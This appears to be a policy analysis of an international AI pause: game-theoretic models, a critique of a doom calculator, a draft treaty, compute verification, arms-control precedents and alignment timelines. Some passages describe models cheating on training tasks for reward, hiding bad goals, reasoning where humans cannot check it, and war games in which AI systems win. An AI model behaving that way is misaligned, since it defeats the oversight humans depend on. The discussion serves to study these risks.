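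Gan turns this into a game with payoffs in arbitrary units. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival gets ahead receives 0.6. If the other side catches the cheat in time, both race and get 1.0. Cheating is no better than complying once the chance of detection reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.

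The monitoring needed to keep that 32% chance reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 at the start, 1.46 after 18 months and 1.80 after 24, because the time for detection shrinks. Before this reduction, complying is worth only 1.5 more than racing. The reduction passes 1.5 in month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than monitor enough. The 6.7% and 2.3% risks for pauses of 24 and 36 months therefore depend on countries continuing to comply after they would prefer to race in the main version of the game.

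The time for detection shrinks as a direct result of the growth in computing power, but the date when the agreement ends depends on payoffs and costs that Gan made up. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, when too little of a 36-month pause would remain for cheating to succeed. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. Month 18.9 isn't a forecast, because nobody has measured the cost of monitoring a pause to within a factor of two.

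The game also counts overtaking a paused leader as a victory in itself. In the main scenario, a leader that did nothing until a 36-month pause ended would still complete the takeoff before a follower that had cheated from the first day. If countries care only about finishing first, the follower gains little by cheating.

The payoffs assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race and 10% under cooperation, but the rest of the model produces risks of 80% and 2.3%. With those figures, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in disaster. Knowing this, the follower could cheat without fear. The leader's threat to restart would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race survivable enough, and the agreement would last only until month 10.4.

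A smaller danger causes the opposite problem. If a full-speed takeoff carried a 25% risk, the leader would readily restart, but both countries would gain less from cooperating and would pay less for monitoring, so the agreement would collapse almost immediately. In this game, more fear makes a treaty more valuable but can also make the punishment for breaking it less credible, so frightened governments won't necessarily keep it.

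Similar countries have more trouble sustaining a pause than unequal ones. A follower that was six months behind, had as much computing power as the leader and relied on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's standard monitoring cost, the two countries could never sustain a pause.

In Gan's model, the agreement would last longer, until month 25.5, if both countries verifiably did the same amount of safety research, because cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more. Gan doesn't model a limit on chips, but the mechanism implies that freezing both countries' computing power would stop the time for detection from shrinking. The model's payoffs are invented, so the record of past treaties is better evidence of how long governments comply.

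### When to pause

Even a leader that can safely pause for a year must decide when to do it. Gan (2026) studies this choice in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* by asking whether a government can keep two promises at once. The first is to limit the hazard in every month (a risk ceiling). The second is to let no level of capability arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed (a deadline). The deadline stands in for a rival that could take the lead if the delay were longer.

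The promises conflict because keeping under the ceiling may take more safety research than the deadline allows. In the main scenario the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in a month at that level. Just running the final model with no safety knowledge would carry a hazard 57 times as high, so research has to halve that hazard almost six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the research productivity Gan assumes. The deadline for the whole takeoff is 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

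One policy comes close to that limit. The developer devotes a full year to safety, then follows its original schedule 12 months late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that used to take half of it needs only an eighth, which leaves the rest for safety research. The developer keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. Under this policy, customers get no AI services for two and a half years.

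Gan set the ceiling so that a developer slowing down to obey it would use exactly 12 months of delay at the assumed yield, so its tightness isn't a finding about AI. Gan also reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%. Neither threshold changed, because the ceiling fell in proportion. A person's P(doom) therefore doesn't determine whether the two promises are compatible, provided that the person wants a correspondingly strict ceiling.

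Most proposals for a pause are less drastic. Suppose a developer stops capability research for 12 months, moves the computing power from that research to safety, and then resumes the old schedule with its usual safety effort. Under Gan's main assumptions, starting this pause as soon as the takeoff begins lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start lowers it further.

Delaying a pause can make sense if safety research becomes more productive as models get stronger, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested, and if lessons from weak models lose much of their value for strong ones. Gan tries a case in which research productivity triples over the takeoff and half of the knowledge fades. The best time to start the pause is then month 9.2, and the risk is 27%, compared with 30% if the pause starts immediately.

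Adding the ceiling can rule out some or all of these dates. The table covers the case in which the yield rises and knowledge fades.

| Ceiling on monthly hazard | Length needed if the pause starts at once | Starts that work for a 12-month pause | Best of these | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 35.5 months | none | – | – |
| 0.15 | 23.5 months | months 13.5 to 15.8 | month 13.5 | 43.2 points |
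| 0.30 | 16 months | months 8.5 to 16.7 | month 9.2 | 47.9 points |
| 0.50 | 10.5 months | months 0 to 17.2 | month 9.2 | 47.9 points |

At the strictest ceiling, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to keep all later models below the limit, but the deadline allows only 12. Even without the rising yield and fading knowledge, it would have to last 17.2 months. Starting the pause later doesn't work either.

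With a ceiling about three times as high, a 12-month pause works if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. Researchers in an earlier pause learn too little that still applies to the final models, and after month 15.8 the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. Starting at month 13.5 reduces the risk most, by 43.2 percentage points, to about 32%.

But an immediate pause would cut P(doom) by 44.8 points. Gan excludes that option only because the hazard would exceed the ceiling in some later month. P(doom) depends on the total hazard, not on the worst month, so someone who wants to lower P(doom) should prefer the immediate pause to one that starts in month 13.5. A ceiling can even allow a very high total hazard. A hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months would add up to a 77% risk, slightly more than the 75% with no rules.

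A government would also need implausible precision to hit these start dates. At the 0.15 ceiling, it would have a window of just over two months and would have to know how far through the takeoff it was. Pausing at once would be a fairly small mistake in this case, three points worse than pausing on the best date. Pausing too late could be much worse, because the developer would already have a dangerous model and little of the danger would be left for research to prevent. The mathematical model leaves out the political risks of pausing early, such as losing public support if the danger seems remote.

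The ceiling also works poorly if safety research is less productive than assumed. If research yields a quarter as much, and the full-speed risk is still 75%, a developer obeying the ceiling would fall 52 months behind schedule and raise the risk by 20 percentage points, because it would spend years running dangerous models. A 12-month pause with extra safety work would still lower the risk by about 20 points.

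If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down throughout the takeoff would raise the risk by about five percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start would lower it by about five, because the developer would return with more computing power and spend less time at each dangerous stage. The extra computing power lowers the risk only because Gan assumes that a big step in capability is no more dangerous when developers take it quickly. Most people regard such an overhang as a danger of pausing.

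### A calculator that favors building AI

The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator*, by contrast, gives a higher probability of doom with a pause than without one. It accompanies *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, a book credited to Sean Hastings and the AI model Grok 4.2. Grok also chose the calculator's default settings. With those settings, the total P(doom), which includes nuclear war and other dangers, is 99.87% with a pause and 17.60% without one. The risk from superintelligence alone is 99.7% with a pause and 9.7% without.

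The calculator assumes that a pause would drive development underground, where 12 secret labs would each build superintelligence. It gives each lab a 38% chance of causing doom. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one lab causes doom is 1 − 0.62^12, which is the calculator's 99.7%.

Independence is a poor assumption because the labs would probably use similar methods, and if superintelligence is hard to control, it is hard for all of them. If their outcomes were fully correlated, so that either all succeeded or all failed, the chance of at least one disaster would be 38%. In an intermediate case, control could be equally likely to be easy or hard, with a risk per lab of 5% if it is easy and 71% if it is hard. The average risk per lab is still 38%, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 73%.

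Without a pause, the calculator has 24 open labs and six secret ones, and applies a different rule. The first open lab to succeed tells everyone how to build safe superintelligence, so extra open labs make the world safer. The risk per lab is also only 8%. The pause therefore looks worse both because its test of success is stricter and because its labs are almost five times as dangerous.

Applying the same test to both worlds changes the comparison:

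| What survival requires | Pause: 12 labs at 38% | No pause: 30 labs at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator's rules | 99.7% | 9.7% |
| Every lab succeeds, independently | 99.7% | 92% |
| The first lab to finish succeeds | 38% | 8% |

The last row uses the same kind of rule as Gan's joint pauses, where the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If every lab had the same 8% risk in both worlds, the pause would look better when every lab has to succeed, with a 63% risk of doom against 92% without it, and would make no difference when only the first lab matters. There is reason to expect secret labs to be more dangerous, since they can't learn openly from one another, but the calculator takes the size of that difference as an input.

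It also assumes that the pause fails. The Lifeboat Foundation considers fewer than 10 labs "very unrealistic", and concedes that a lower number would represent "a pause that actually works". This is equivalent to setting *h*, the chance that a ban holds, to zero in the earlier formula for P(doom | ban). The 99.7% illustrates how bad a failed pause could be under pessimistic assumptions, but is not evidence about whether a pause would fail.

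Even with the AI risk corrected, the calculator would still give a higher probability of doom with a pause than without one. With fully correlated labs, the total for a pause would be about 75%. Even if no lab ever built superintelligence, it would be 59%, because the default settings give a 31% chance of doom from nuclear war, 24% from engineered viruses, 15% from self-replicating nanotechnology and 9% from physics experiments. The nuclear figure includes 12 points for airstrikes to enforce the pause. In the calculator's scenario without a pause, safe superintelligence arrives in time to cut each of these four risks to 3% or less. Someone who thinks the four risks are much smaller can move the sliders and get a different result.

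## Would a ban hold? Treaties, verification and war games

Neither the Lifeboat Foundation's calculator nor Gan's game shows how long real governments would keep a ban. The chance that they would keep one, *h* in the earlier formula, depends on what it requires of them and how easily they could cheat. The history of arms control provides some evidence about this chance.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), governance researchers at MIRI, wrote a complete draft of a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI systems from becoming more capable until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

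The main rule limits training runs, which give a model its abilities, by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. A second rule forbids keeping more than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table's last column, which is not in the draft, shows how long 16 H100s would take to complete a run of each size at half their top speed.

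| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Coalition must approve and monitor it | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |

The two rules work well together, since the largest cluster anyone could legally keep unmonitored would take two years to exceed the training limit. The limit is also strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much computing power as the draft would permit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model over time.

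Better algorithms could eventually make the training limit useless, so the draft also restricts research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the ban harder to verify. Research is much harder to police than chips, because a researcher can work on an algorithm with a laptop and a few small experiments. The coalition would have to rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers.

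The coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refuse to cooperate, and would disrupt their AI projects as a last resort. MIRI's team argues that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter or detect projects elsewhere. If so, whether the ban holds depends mostly on the United States and China.

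*Article XV*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, is meant to discourage countries from leaving. A country that withdraws must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The remaining members can still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These terms might restrain a small country, but it is hard to see how anyone could make the United States or China give up its chips after it withdrew.

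Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the ban would sacrifice useful AI and the United States' technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist. They don't estimate how likely it would be to last.

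### What inspectors could find

Inspectors would need to check that known data centers do only what their owners declare, and that nobody has secret ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to monitor, because advanced AI requires it.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, using chip companies' sales records to find those outside giant data centers. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

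Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is less confident. He notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He also argues that verification would still require trust, because each side would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring devices, and the people who interpret the results.

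Estimates of how much computing power a country could hide are fairly small. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the scenario's authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. Alexander reports that even a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. This is reassuring for a ten-year slowdown, but less so for a ban that might have to last 30 years.

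A secret project would also find it easier to catch up with open projects under a ban, because the open projects would have stopped improving. Under a controlled slowdown, they would still be improving and would have far more chips than the secret project. One branch of AI 2040 gives the secret project about 500,000 H100s in 2029, when the world has about 200 million. Running at half speed, those chips would reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 33 minutes. In 100 days, they could carry out a training run more than 4,000 times as large as the limit.

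On the other hand, a ban would leave a secret project with less to copy. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that 38% of progress in AI would leak to secret projects if researchers published their training code and algorithms, as the scenario recommends. If researchers worked in near-total isolation, only 7% would leak, but the public would learn nothing to help it judge whether AI was safe. A ban on the research itself would avoid much of this dilemma. Whether having less to copy would outweigh the advantage a secret project gains when legal development stands still depends on how much the project could discover by itself.

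Small clusters are another weak point. Clark (2025) describes a Google DeepMind method for training one model across several distant data centers with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. He warns that such training undermines policies that rely on watching the largest sites. If 200 groups of 16 H100s worked together without losing speed, they could carry out about 10^26 operations in a year, or 100 times the draft's limit. The chips would cost about $100 million, and each cluster would be small enough to escape monitoring. A real network would lose some speed, and 200 sites would have many potential whistleblowers, but the 16-chip rule alone wouldn't prevent such a project.

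Alexander expects this problem to get worse. Eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous model, and then neither country could be sure that the other had no hidden project. He thinks a deal must achieve its purpose within a few decades, before that happens. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears it could happen sooner, because researchers might publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. The commenter therefore wants governments to restrict AI publications as well as giant data centers. MIRI's limits on research are meant to address this danger, but they are the part of its treaty that inspectors would find hardest to check.

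### How long a deal might last

A deal can also fail openly, by dissolving or losing most of its effect. Lifland estimates the risk of such deal decline for an international slowdown or pause at roughly 35% to 40% within five years. He splits the risk about evenly between dissolution and severe impairment, and says the figure has "high error bars". Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's ten-year estimate is roughly 48%.

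If the five-year figure is 37.5%, a deal has a 62.5% chance of lasting five years and a 52% chance of lasting ten. Its risk of collapse is then about 9% a year for the first five years and less than 4% a year for the next five. In Gan's game, by contrast, countries find it harder to comply over time because they accumulate chips. Lifland thinks better AI could help countries develop technology that stabilizes their deal, so he guesses that a full stop would be more likely to weaken than a controlled slowdown, though he isn't confident.

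The table extends these figures to 30 years, beyond the published estimates. One column uses the lower risk after year five, and the other uses the first five years' risk throughout, on the assumption that the risk would not fall without new AI to stabilize the ban.

| Years the safety work takes | Chance the deal lasts, if the yearly risk falls after year five | Chance the deal lasts, if the yearly risk stays the same |
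|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 52% | 39% |
| 20 | 36% | 15% |
| 30 | 25% | 6% |

In this report's first worked example, where a failed ban made AI more dangerous, the ban needed at least a 40% chance of holding. It would have that chance if the safety work took ten years and the yearly risk fell, but not if the work took 20 years. When failure only returned the AI risk to its old level, a 10% chance was enough, and every figure in the table meets that threshold except the 6% in the last column.

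Lifland's preference for Plan A is consistent with these odds. On the assumptions used earlier, a ban would need a 64% to 72% chance of holding to be less risky than Plan A, and even a five-year ban's chance is just below that range. But the table counts every decline as a failure, and an impaired deal might still slow developers down. If only dissolution counted as failure, the chance of a ban lasting five years would be about 81%.

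*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds a separate risk of about 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other countries to act. If this risk were independent of deal decline, a slowdown would have about a 40% chance of avoiding both in its first ten years. But the risks probably overlap, since discovering a secret project is a good reason to abandon a treaty.

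### What happened in the war games

War games are another way to study how a deal might fare. People play governments, companies and AI systems, which can reveal steps that a written plan omits, such as what a president does when a rival refuses to answer. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* draws partly on such exercises.

The results of the war games depend heavily on which country wants the deal. One participant described two games. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried country, while the other players behaved roughly as the participants expected them to in reality. China couldn't persuade the United States to stop, even Brazil, an economic partner, was afraid to support its proposal, and the AI systems won easily.

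The second game started only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. Two games are too few to establish a failure rate, particularly when the players share the designers' ideas about AI. Still, the contrast suggests that a ban is much more likely to work if the leading country wants it, because that country has the most to offer and can put the most pressure on others.

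*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises run by the research organization RAND on how the US would respond to human-level AI. Participants who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The belief that AI is powerful enough to justify a ban can therefore also make people want to win the race, if they think the winner could control what it built.

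### The record of past agreements

Real treaties are better evidence than war games, though none has required quite what an AI ban would require. The table covers nine prominent arms agreements.

| Agreement | In force from | Cheating | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923 | Japan built cruisers over the weight limit | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 |
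| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | No known deliberate test above ground by its three original members | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Iraq, Libya and North Korea ran secret nuclear programs | North Korea left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | The Soviet Union built a prohibited radar | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program | None |
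| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 | The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile | The United States left in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Syria used chemical weapons after joining | None |
| New START | 2011 | Russia refused inspections | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | Inspectors found Iran in compliance while the United States took part | The United States left in 2018 |

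Of the nine agreements, only the Iran deal lost a major party within ten years, a rate of 11%. The AI Futures Project's ten-year estimate implies about a 24% chance of dissolution, if dissolution still makes up half of the total. Nine hand-picked agreements are too few to show whether 11% or 24% is closer to the true rate. The sample also favors agreements that last, because governments tend to sign treaties that require them to give up little, while an AI ban would make them give up a technology they expect to transform their economies and armies.

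Cheating or obstruction was far more common than early withdrawal, so a ban might be more likely to fail gradually through violations than to end with an open withdrawal. This matters for the probability of doom because the remaining members may not know that they need to respond. The United States' withdrawal from the Iran deal was public knowledge within hours, whereas the Soviet biological weapons program continued for nearly two decades after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

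That program is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its work on anthrax, plague and smallpox under cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments didn't learn the scale of the program until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

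The convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes biological weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Large AI data centers are easier to find, so a ban with the monitoring that MIRI proposes should do better. But secret research on algorithms would be hard to detect, as Biopreparat was. A former leader of the program later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, so verification has to catch violators and also reassure the countries that comply.

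In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where other countries could detect them. It left out underground tests because the three governments couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty held, but the American and Soviet governments each went on to carry out more tests underground than they had carried out in total before it. An AI ban that limited giant training runs but not research might also be obeyed while developers found another way to get the same result.

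The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better record than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only partly responsible, because American security guarantees and pressure on allies also discouraged new programs. Still, it is evidence that governments can restrain a powerful technology for more than half a century.

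Iraq's nuclear program shows that inspectors can miss undeclared sites. During the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq pursued a bomb in secret. They discovered the extent of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then gave inspectors wider powers. A comparable mistake might defeat an AI ban. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons is useful even if a few more countries get them, but if building superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, a single violator who succeeds in building it could cause the catastrophe.

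Supporters of a full stop also point to human cloning. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned cloning people. Nobody is known to have done it, although there is no worldwide treaty with inspectors. The taboo on editing genes that children inherit proved weaker. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a court later sent him to prison.

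Both cases show that a shared belief that something is wrong can restrain people without much policing. But cloning a person offers governments and companies little, whereas AI already earns companies a lot of money and could give governments military power. He Jiankui's experiment also mostly harmed the children involved. The taboo could survive one person breaking it, but a ban on superintelligence might not.

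Kokotajlo thinks AI could be easier to restrain than nuclear weapons in one respect. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, but he thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would turn on its makers under current conditions. Leaders who believed him would have much less reason to cheat on a ban, while those who thought their own scientists could control a superintelligence would have far more reason to cheat than the Soviet Union had with anthrax. Whether a ban holds may therefore depend on whether leaders keep believing in the danger through years when, if the ban works, nothing terrible happens.

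### Whose terms?

Friedman argues that inspections can't save a deal whose terms suit only one side. Plan A would give China access to American research and time for its companies to catch up, so it would appeal to Beijing but probably be unacceptable to Washington. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The Iran deal supports part of his argument, since a new American president withdrew from it even though inspectors could tell whether Iran was complying.

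He adds that each government lacks abilities the plan needs. The United States can't easily direct private companies and state governments, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its industry but is poorly suited to independent audits and openness about military projects.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it contains no procedure for settling disputes. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. Each country can destroy the other's new data centers, which the scenario places in vulnerable locations so that neither side can use them to race if the deal collapses. The critic doubts that governments would leave their data centers open to attack without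 first knowing how they would settle disputes.

The critic also points out that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal, such as missiles on radar, while the sign that a rival's AI had become dangerous might be a panel of experts who disagree. One of the scenario's authors replied that he would welcome a better system, but that openness and the ability to destroy data centers would still be better than the present situation. That may be true once the deal exists, but the lack of a procedure could stop countries from signing it.

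A full stop would avoid many of these arguments. Its supporters want no new AI trained until there is a very strong consensus that it's a good idea. Inspectors would mostly need to establish whether a large training run had taken place, whereas a controlled slowdown would require officials to judge repeatedly whether a more capable model was safe, while companies pressed them to approve it. Lifland agrees that the first phase of a full stop is simpler and harder to get wrong.

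A simple rule is also easier to defend politically. If governments agree that nobody may go beyond today's models, any country that asks for an exception is plainly asking to change the deal, whereas under a limit that rises every year, each country can argue that its next step is within the spirit of the agreement. In this respect, a ban could last longer than Lifland expects, even without better AI to stabilize it.

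But a full stop would still have to either freeze each company where it is or let the others catch up with the leader, as *AI Breakout Time* points out. The first option would lock in China's disadvantage and the second would erase the American lead, so Friedman's objection applies to a ban as well. The post argues for a limit set so that even a skilled, well-funded team would need at least a certain amount of time to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. This would target the danger more directly than counting operations, but experts would have to estimate the time, and a ban would be less simple.

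Governments might also start with a slowdown and move to a ban later. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Soares, who doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut everything down. A slowdown treaty would need less political will than a ban, but moving to a ban would depend on leaders reading the evidence correctly while more capable AI was making their countries rich.

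### Political will in late 2026

Neither government is close to accepting a ban. On September 30, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a deal with technology leaders that relies on companies to regulate themselves. According to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the document has fewer than 400 words. It calls for "robust internal controls" against dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and asks companies to ensure their AI doesn't hack other systems "in unintended ways". A ban would require binding limits and foreign inspectors in American data centers.

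Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes an administration that has attacked other countries and international organizations for trying to coordinate AI rules. The administration has still kept some work on cybersecurity and alignment, which a treaty would have to cover, and officials recognize that AI could cause a catastrophe in these areas. So it is hostile to international rules but not entirely indifferent to the danger.

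A column in Jewish World Review reports that the two countries said they would resume official discussions of AI safety after a two-year halt. It recommends the modest goal of each side learning what the other fears and what it is doing about it. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a leading Chinese university, has also urged both governments to make AI safety an important topic in high-level meetings.

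AI Safety in China, a newsletter, summarizes one Chinese expert's conditions for cooperation with the United States. She wants talks to cover only a few high-risk problems, including the loss of control over autonomous systems, and wants both sides to share information. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews and compliance rules that the United States defined alone. These conditions leave room for a treaty that the two countries write together, but the subjects she lists suit a hotline and shared safety tests much better than a ban.

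Even willing leaders would have trouble turning talks into enforceable rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, the people who best understand how to test AI models often lack political authority, while those with authority often lack the expertise. Governments could build institutions that have both during a crisis, but MIRI's treaty would need them from the day it took effect.

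Today's politics are better evidence of whether governments will sign a ban than of whether they would keep it. Lifland's estimates of deal decline assume a deal already exists, and governments that had agreed to inspect each other's data centers would be far more worried about AI than those of late 2026. If campaigners instead pushed a ban through reluctant governments, perhaps after a scare that soon faded, its chance of lasting five years could be well below 62.5%.

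## What the extra time would buy

Even a ban that holds for decades only postpones the danger unless people use the time to learn how to make AI safer. Its benefit therefore depends on how much each extra year raises the chance of successful alignment.

Larsen, one of the leaders of AI 2040, wants to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an online debate about shutting AI down instead, he said that what mattered was how alignment success varies with lead time. He and his colleagues were trying to survey the thinkers they most respected on this question, but they don't appear to have published any results. The closest published survey is probably *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, from 2021, which went to researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organizations.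 Each person gave two answers, not an estimate for every length of delay, so the survey can't show how much another year would help.

Greenblatt's and Lifland's estimates for different plans give a rough idea of how much extra time lowers the risk. Plan C has a few months of lead time, and Plan A has ten years. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of the risk is 13 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan C, or about 1.4 points per extra year. Lifland's is 32 points lower, or about 3.4 per extra year. The extra time may not account for the whole difference, because the plans also differ in who acts and how seriously.

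The shape of the curve depends on what kind of problem alignment is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares alignment with other hard problems, using a scale proposed by Chris Olah of Anthropic. One of these problems is P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. The essay's estimates of how much work each problem has taken come from AI models.

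| Problem | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry, up to the end of the Apollo program | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years |

The author guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done. If the work so far amounts to 10,000 person-years, the whole job would need 50,000 to 100,000, more than steam engines needed and far less than Apollo. The rest would take 2,000 people 20 to 45 years, or 10,000 people four to nine. On this view, a government that wants a shorter ban can pay for more researchers.

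If alignment is more like P versus NP, extra people help much less. The curve stays almost flat until somebody has the right idea, so a two-year pause would probably achieve nothing, while a 40-year ban might be long enough to solve the problem. The essay's author thinks alignment is less likely to be this kind of problem, because safety work in most fields consists of adding one precaution after another, but can't rule it out.

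### What developers would do differently

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers could use more time to, for example, fix flawed training tasks. Some of the coding tasks that companies train their models on are impossible to solve honestly, so a model can earn a reward on them only by cheating. Companies try to find and fix these tasks, but a company in a race has more urgent things to do. More time would mean cleaner data and probably models less inclined to cheat.

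The extra time would also let developers accept a "safety tax", meaning a safer design that costs more or works more slowly. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written words, which people can read and check for signs of a plot. In Kokotajlo's example, a model that reasoned in its own internal code might be five times as efficient, so a company that refused to build one would fall behind. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already relied less on written reasoning than earlier models, months earlier than AI 2027 had predicted such a change.

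Kokotajlo also expects that developers will have to stop several times, reassess, and restart some training runs with a different design. They can't just fix each fault as it appears, because a clever model with bad goals might hide them until it no longer needed to. He thinks all this will take much more than three months and probably more than a year.

He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. But if people spent part of the decade developing trustworthy AI researchers, and then ran a billion of them at 100 times human speed, he finds it plausible that these AIs would solve the problem in a few years. A ban on more capable AI would rule out that help.

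### Slowing down or stopping

Lifland considers Plan S, the full shutdown, a big improvement on a race or on America acting alone, but worse than Plan A, the controlled slowdown. He prefers Plan A because a deal might collapse. If it collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have spent that time studying more advanced AI and getting useful work out of it, while those under Plan S would have had much less help from AI. If collapse were very unlikely, he would rate the two plans about equally, and perhaps prefer Plan S.

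The simplified example in the table shows how the length of the deal affects the choice. Under the more optimistic of the earlier projections, 37.5% of deals fail within five years and 25% last 30 years. In this example, the early failures last three years and the remaining 37.5% of deals last ten. The chances of success are invented, though they start from Lifland's estimate of about 25% for a race. Plan A takes ten years to complete, so a longer deal doesn't improve its chances.

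| How long the deal lasts | Probability | Success under Plan A | Success under Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 37.5% | 45% | 32% |
| 10 years | 37.5% | 75% | 45% |
| 30 years | 25% | 75% | 90% |
| Average | | 64% | 51% |

Plan A does better here even though Plan S has the best single outcome. Plan S would match it if the deal had about a 59% chance of lasting 30 years and the remaining probability were split evenly between the other two rows. Plan A's chance of success could also be lower if AI turned out to be less useful for safety research, or if officials sometimes approved a model they shouldn't have. If it fell to 40% after three years and 55% after ten, Plan A's average would be 49%, slightly below Plan S's, even with no change in how long deals last.

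Supporters of Plan S think something like this second version is more realistic. One of them argues that nobody knows how to write rules that reliably separate good safety arguments from bad ones, so Plan A makes sense only if governments are surprisingly competent. Another doubts that dozens of companies would all use the best available precautions, year after year. A third objection is that current AI isn't good at the tasks that hold alignment research back, so even a lot of AI help would do little to shorten the work.

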